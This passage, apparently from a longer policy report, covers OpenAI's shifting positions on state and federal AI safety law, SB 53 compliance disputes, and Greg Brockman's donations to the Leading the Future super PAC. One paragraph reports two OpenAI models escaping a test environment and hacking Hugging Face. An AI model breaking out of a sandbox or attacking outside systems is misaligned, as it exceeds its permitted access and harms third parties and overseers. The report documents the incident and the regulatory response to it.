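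Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* reports that Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views, and that most of the industry stayed neutral. Transformer reported that tech companies were nonetheless "quietly pushing back". OpenAI's conduct was therefore fairly normal for its industry.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, endorsed SB 53 even though it said it would have preferred federal rules. A company could therefore want a single national standard without seeking an exemption from California's. Complying with the bill would not have cost OpenAI much more than it cost Anthropic, since both companies already published safety frameworks.

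### From preemption to "reverse federalism"

OpenAI wanted federal law to displace state AI rules well before it wrote to Newsom. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would exempt participating companies from state rules on frontier models. Lehane later proposed a similar arrangement to California. In a post about his letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state laws "could slow innovation without improving safety".

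In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Altman told senators that month that he would welcome a single light-touch federal approach, but he did not commit to a ten-year ban. The Senate removed the ban in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

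With Congress deadlocked, Lehane tried to get large states to pass matching laws that Congress could later adopt, a plan he called "reverse federalism". He told Politico that these states were going to regulate anyway, and that the question was "what kind" of regulation. He modelled the plan on the industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which many privacy advocates regarded as giveaways. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, which Brockman helps to fund, was spending to get state AI laws overridden, as Stan pointed out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026).

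SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" that their models caused, PPC Land reported. To qualify, a developer had to meet basic transparency requirements and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped draft liability bills, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible". OpenAI's spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology.

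A month later, in written testimony published in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company did not support the shield in SB 3444 and had merely been "silent" on it. This is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's central provision and the bill's own sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

Even so, OpenAI did change its position. It endorsed a stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which copied much of SB 53 and added yearly independent audits. New York had earlier dropped audits from its RAISE Act because of industry opposition. Calvin had expected OpenAI to press for a bill without audits, and told Politico that the company's stance looked like "a deliberate reset". The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 that spring.

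OpenAI also changed what it wanted from Congress. Its June proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), no longer treated a voluntary agreement as enough. OpenAI asked Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, to make federal testing mandatory for the most capable models once CAISI was ready, and to avoid blanket protection from liability. It said Congress should preempt state laws on the same risks only with this framework "in place". In September, Lehane (2026) added in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acts.

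He also endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessors, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. The legislature had already passed all four, so his support came too late to affect its votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that Newsom signed two of them that week.

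OpenAI still wants federal preemption, but it now accepts much stronger duties in return and says that state laws should stand until Congress replaces them.

### The safety case for and against one standard

A single national standard could make AI safer. Developers release the same model in every state, so fifty different reporting rules could take up staff time without revealing much more about it. Federal testers can also use classified information on weapons and cyberattacks. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that states should not be left to manage national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, and that a common US standard would make an international one easier to reach.

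The danger is that federal preemption could end SB 53 before the federal system works. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's proposal, points out that Congress could preempt state laws quickly, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. For example, there are still no agreed ways to measure loss of control.

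OpenAI's condition that the federal framework be "in place" partly addresses this, but a framework can be enacted before anyone can operate it. Lehane called a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward" without insisting on a working system. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws for three years.

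Khan also noticed that under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government stop a model that failed testing. OpenAI's plan would still add a government test before release, which SB 53 does not require. It could be a good trade for safety if Congress first set up the tests and funded them properly.

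### OpenAI under SB 53

In February 2026, The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, became the first to publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards for such a model against misalignment, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about their compliance.

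OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, Fortune (2026) reported. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both high cyber risk and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. California has announced no finding on the complaint.

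OpenAI's reading may be correct. But SB 53 holds developers to rules they write themselves, so the law works poorly if a company can decide what an unclear rule means on the day it releases a model. Under Lehane's 2025 proposal, OpenAI's agreement with CAISI would have counted as compliance in California, so this dispute would not have arisen there.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of states told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. OpenAI disclosed the incident even though, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules.

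In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organisation's systems, and strengthen their security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors by raising their costs, but might be needed anyway. This concern about competition would be more serious if California extended the rules to companies below the law's revenue threshold.

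## Greg Brockman, Leading the Future and the groups formed against it

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and asked Newsom for an exemption from state AI rules. Its backers, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg and Anna Brockman, had committed more than $100 million. They modeled it on Fairshake, the super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections, and the two networks share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Leading the Future mainly sought a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws. OpenAI was also lobbying for federal preemption, so it matters whether Brockman's money was really separate from the company.

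### How much the Brockmans gave

Reports put the Brockmans' political giving at either $25 million or $50 million, partly because there are two different sums of $50 million. Leading the Future said the couple would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In the autumn of 2025 the couple gave $50 million in total, half to Leading the Future and half to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump.

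Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future's filing for 2025 lists $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans, both dated 12 September. The second $25 million was due in the first quarter of 2026, but Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for that quarter shows only one contribution, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Brockmans' money did not come in the second quarter either. The couple therefore gave half of what the super PAC had said they would.

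Each spouse also gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., according to The Independent's *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives the same $25 million total. Brockman's largest earlier federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

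The totals for the whole network are harder to pin down, because its leaders announced much larger sums than its super PACs reported.

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over $100 million | Commitments at the launch in August 2025 |
| $125 million | The network's own figure for money raised in 2025 |
| $50.3 million | Leading the Future's receipts for 2025, as filed with the FEC |
| Over $140 million | The network's own figure by April 2026 |
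| $75.8 million | Leading the Future's receipts from its launch to June 2026, as filed |

The two main affiliates raised only about $750,000 from other donors in 2025, so the filings account for about $51 million of the $125 million. Some of the difference is probably money for the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors, and some may be pledges, such as the Brockmans' missing $25 million. The $140 million figure that Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) attributes to the network itself is therefore a poor guide to what it could spend on elections. Based on the filings, the Brockmans supplied half of Leading the Future's money in 2025 and a third of everything it had raised by mid-2026.

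### How the network spends its money

Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs. Think Big supports or opposes Democrats, and American Mission supports Republicans. NOTUS reported that Think Big, American Mission and the nonprofit Build American AI each received $5 million in 2025. The three payments cannot all have come from Leading the Future's super PAC account, which paid out only $11.0 million in total that year. The transfers grew in 2026, with Think Big and American Mission receiving $10 million each in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

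The affiliates spend this money on "independent expenditures", mostly advertisements, which they may not coordinate with a candidate. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million of these across 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and 22% opposed a single Democrat, Alex Bores.

Dividing the work by party lets the same donors pay for opposite messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas advertisement calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Gober is a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing Brockman at the time. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending in Texas's congressional races by mid-March.

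Build American AI works under looser rules. A nonprofit of its type can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities each year how much it raised. Citation Needed says that Build American AI presents industry-funded "grassroots" campaigning as broad public support.

The super PACs' spending is also hard to trace. They have paid more than $30 million through two new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC in May 2026 that this hides which consultants and advertisers ultimately receive the money. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC did not have enough members to rule on the complaint.

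### The RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a Democratic member of New York's State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025. It required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

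Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

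OpenAI welcomed the law when Hochul signed it, but repeated that it wanted federal rules. Leading the Future had already made Bores, the law's author, its first target. In November 2025 the group's leaders called his bill an example of the patchwork of state laws that would slow American progress. So from December onwards, OpenAI's president was a main funder of a campaign to keep Bores out of Congress, although OpenAI itself had accepted the law.

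Bores was running to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers much of Manhattan. Voters there were unlikely to reject a Democrat for regulating AI companies, and Think Big's best-known advertisements instead accused him of profiting from immigration enforcement when he worked at Palantir, a data analysis company with government contracts. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its immigration enforcement work. The attack was odd coming from this network, since one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir.

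Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, while groups favouring AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). About $15 million of that came from a rival network, Public First (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores finished second in the June 2026 Democratic primary, a few thousand votes behind Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly.

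The result is weak evidence that Leading the Future's spending worked. Bores lost although his side outspent the group by more than two to one, and almost anything could have decided a race this close. Lasher, a former aide to Nadler, had strengths of his own. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that he had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Even if the advertisements defeated Bores, they did not give the industry a friendlier member of Congress.

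Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that Leading the Future's attacks on Bores backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The attacks did make Bores better known. But early polls mostly measure name recognition, and $19 million of friendly spending would lift almost any candidate, so backlash cannot explain all of his rise.

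The money may have most affected state legislators who were not on the ballot. They now know that sponsoring an AI bill could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, though it isn't possible to tell from one primary how many were deterred.

### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Public First is structured much like the network it opposes. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and received $20 million from Anthropic. Three super PACs are tied to it: Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, Axios reported.

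One objection is that Public First serves Anthropic in the same way that opponents of Leading the Future say it serves OpenAI. Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* quotes a description of the contest as "effectively a proxy war" between the two companies. Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be used on elections, but a nonprofit with $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, and the public cannot see who the original donors were.

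OpenAI compares favorably with Anthropic in one respect, because Anthropic put company money into a political network and OpenAI did not. Anthropic may also gain commercially from rules that it already follows and some competitors do not. But Anthropic gave in its own name to a group whose aims matched its stated policy, so voters and employees could hold it responsible for the gift, while it is harder to hold OpenAI responsible for Brockman's donations.

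Guardrails Alliance is newer and much smaller. Democratic organisers founded it, tech workers fund it, and it campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules. Fearn reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000 by July 2026. One of them, research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, and another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores. He told WIRED that years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

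Guardrails Alliance also depends on a few donors with strong views, some of whom work in the field it wants governments to take more seriously. It differs from Leading the Future mainly in scale, having raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1% of Leading the Future's receipts. Its donors were also opposing their own company's president, which is hard to explain as self-interest. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, gave OpenAI some credit for this, because the employees evidently felt free to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

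### The general election

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October the AI super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats. The exception was South Carolina, where American Mission and a late addition to the network, Building the Future, spent about $5 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Building the Future, which promotes data centres, spent all of its $2.5 million on her. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

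In the closest November races, most Republicans lost whichever AI network had backed them, which suggests that party mattered more than AI. Public First therefore went too far in calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day, so the industry had good reason to worry about its popularity. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. According to Stan, Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

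### Whether the money was OpenAI's

Brockman told WIRED that his political donations serve OpenAI's mission. In a post on New Year's Eve 2025, he had written that the United States must work closely with "builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive. On this view, a patchwork of bad laws would slow a technology that could help everyone, and a wealthy person who believes that should act on it.

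The belief may well be sincere, but it explains some of the spending better than the rest. A donor who wants good federal rules has a reason to support candidates who would write them. It is less clear how humanity benefits from advertisements about Palantir, or from $25 million for a super PAC devoted to Trump. He did sign an order against state AI laws three months after the gift, but he already favoured light regulation, and there is no evidence that the money influenced him.

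OpenAI maintains that the donations have nothing to do with the company. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and has no employee-funded PAC. It describes Brockman's support for Leading the Future as personal and says that OpenAI "does not direct" the network or have "visibility into their operations". It also says that no outside political group represents the company's views.

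The FEC filings support the claim about money, since they list the Brockmans as the donors and OpenAI only as Greg Brockman's employer. The claim of distance is weaker, because press reports said Lehane, who had earlier helped shape Fairshake's strategy, also helped create the network. Those reports do not strictly contradict OpenAI, which wrote only about the network's current operations. But the company could not fairly present Leading the Future as an unrelated group if one of its senior executives had helped set it up. The Tech Oversight Project, co-publisher of *The OpenAI Files*, did not accept that OpenAI and the network were separate.

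Brockman's role makes his political giving even harder to separate from OpenAI's interests, because as president he helps run a company whose costs depend on the laws that Leading the Future wants to override. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company". He said boards should consider the consequences when such giving overlaps with the company's regulatory interests. OpenAI has not said whether its board did so, although the Charter promises to minimise employees' conflicts of interest.

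OpenAI also wrote that political groups should be "honest about whom they represent" and should avoid astroturfing, meaning paid campaigns disguised as grassroots ones. Critics had accused Leading the Future's nonprofit of failing to meet this standard, but OpenAI did not apply it to the network by name.

### The staff protest and Brockman's withdrawal

OpenAI's employees had been objecting for some time. In May 2026 they questioned Lehane about Leading the Future at a staff meeting. Some saw Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan cites. In an interview that month, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon showed staff the company's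 statement on 1 June before it went out.

Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and about how much of a distraction it had become. He wrote that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly. The New York Times revealed the message on 30 September, more than three months later. Until then, voters and candidates could still have supposed that another $25 million was coming.

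How much the protest mattered is disputed. Lovely credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down, and Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal. Brockman's message supports their accounts, because the only reason he gave was the effect on the company and its staff. But the second payment was due by the end of March, so he had already let the deadline pass before the May meeting and the June messages. He may have been responding to earlier complaints, his own doubts about the spending, or the approaching Musk trial. The protest probably led him to decide against a payment he had until then only delayed. Neither the Brockmans' representative nor Leading the Future would comment to the Times.

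The decision did little damage to the network, which already had $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, and it came too late to affect the campaign against Bores, whose primary was less than two weeks away. It also weakened the idea that the donations were purely private, since Brockman said he had changed his plans because of their effect on OpenAI.
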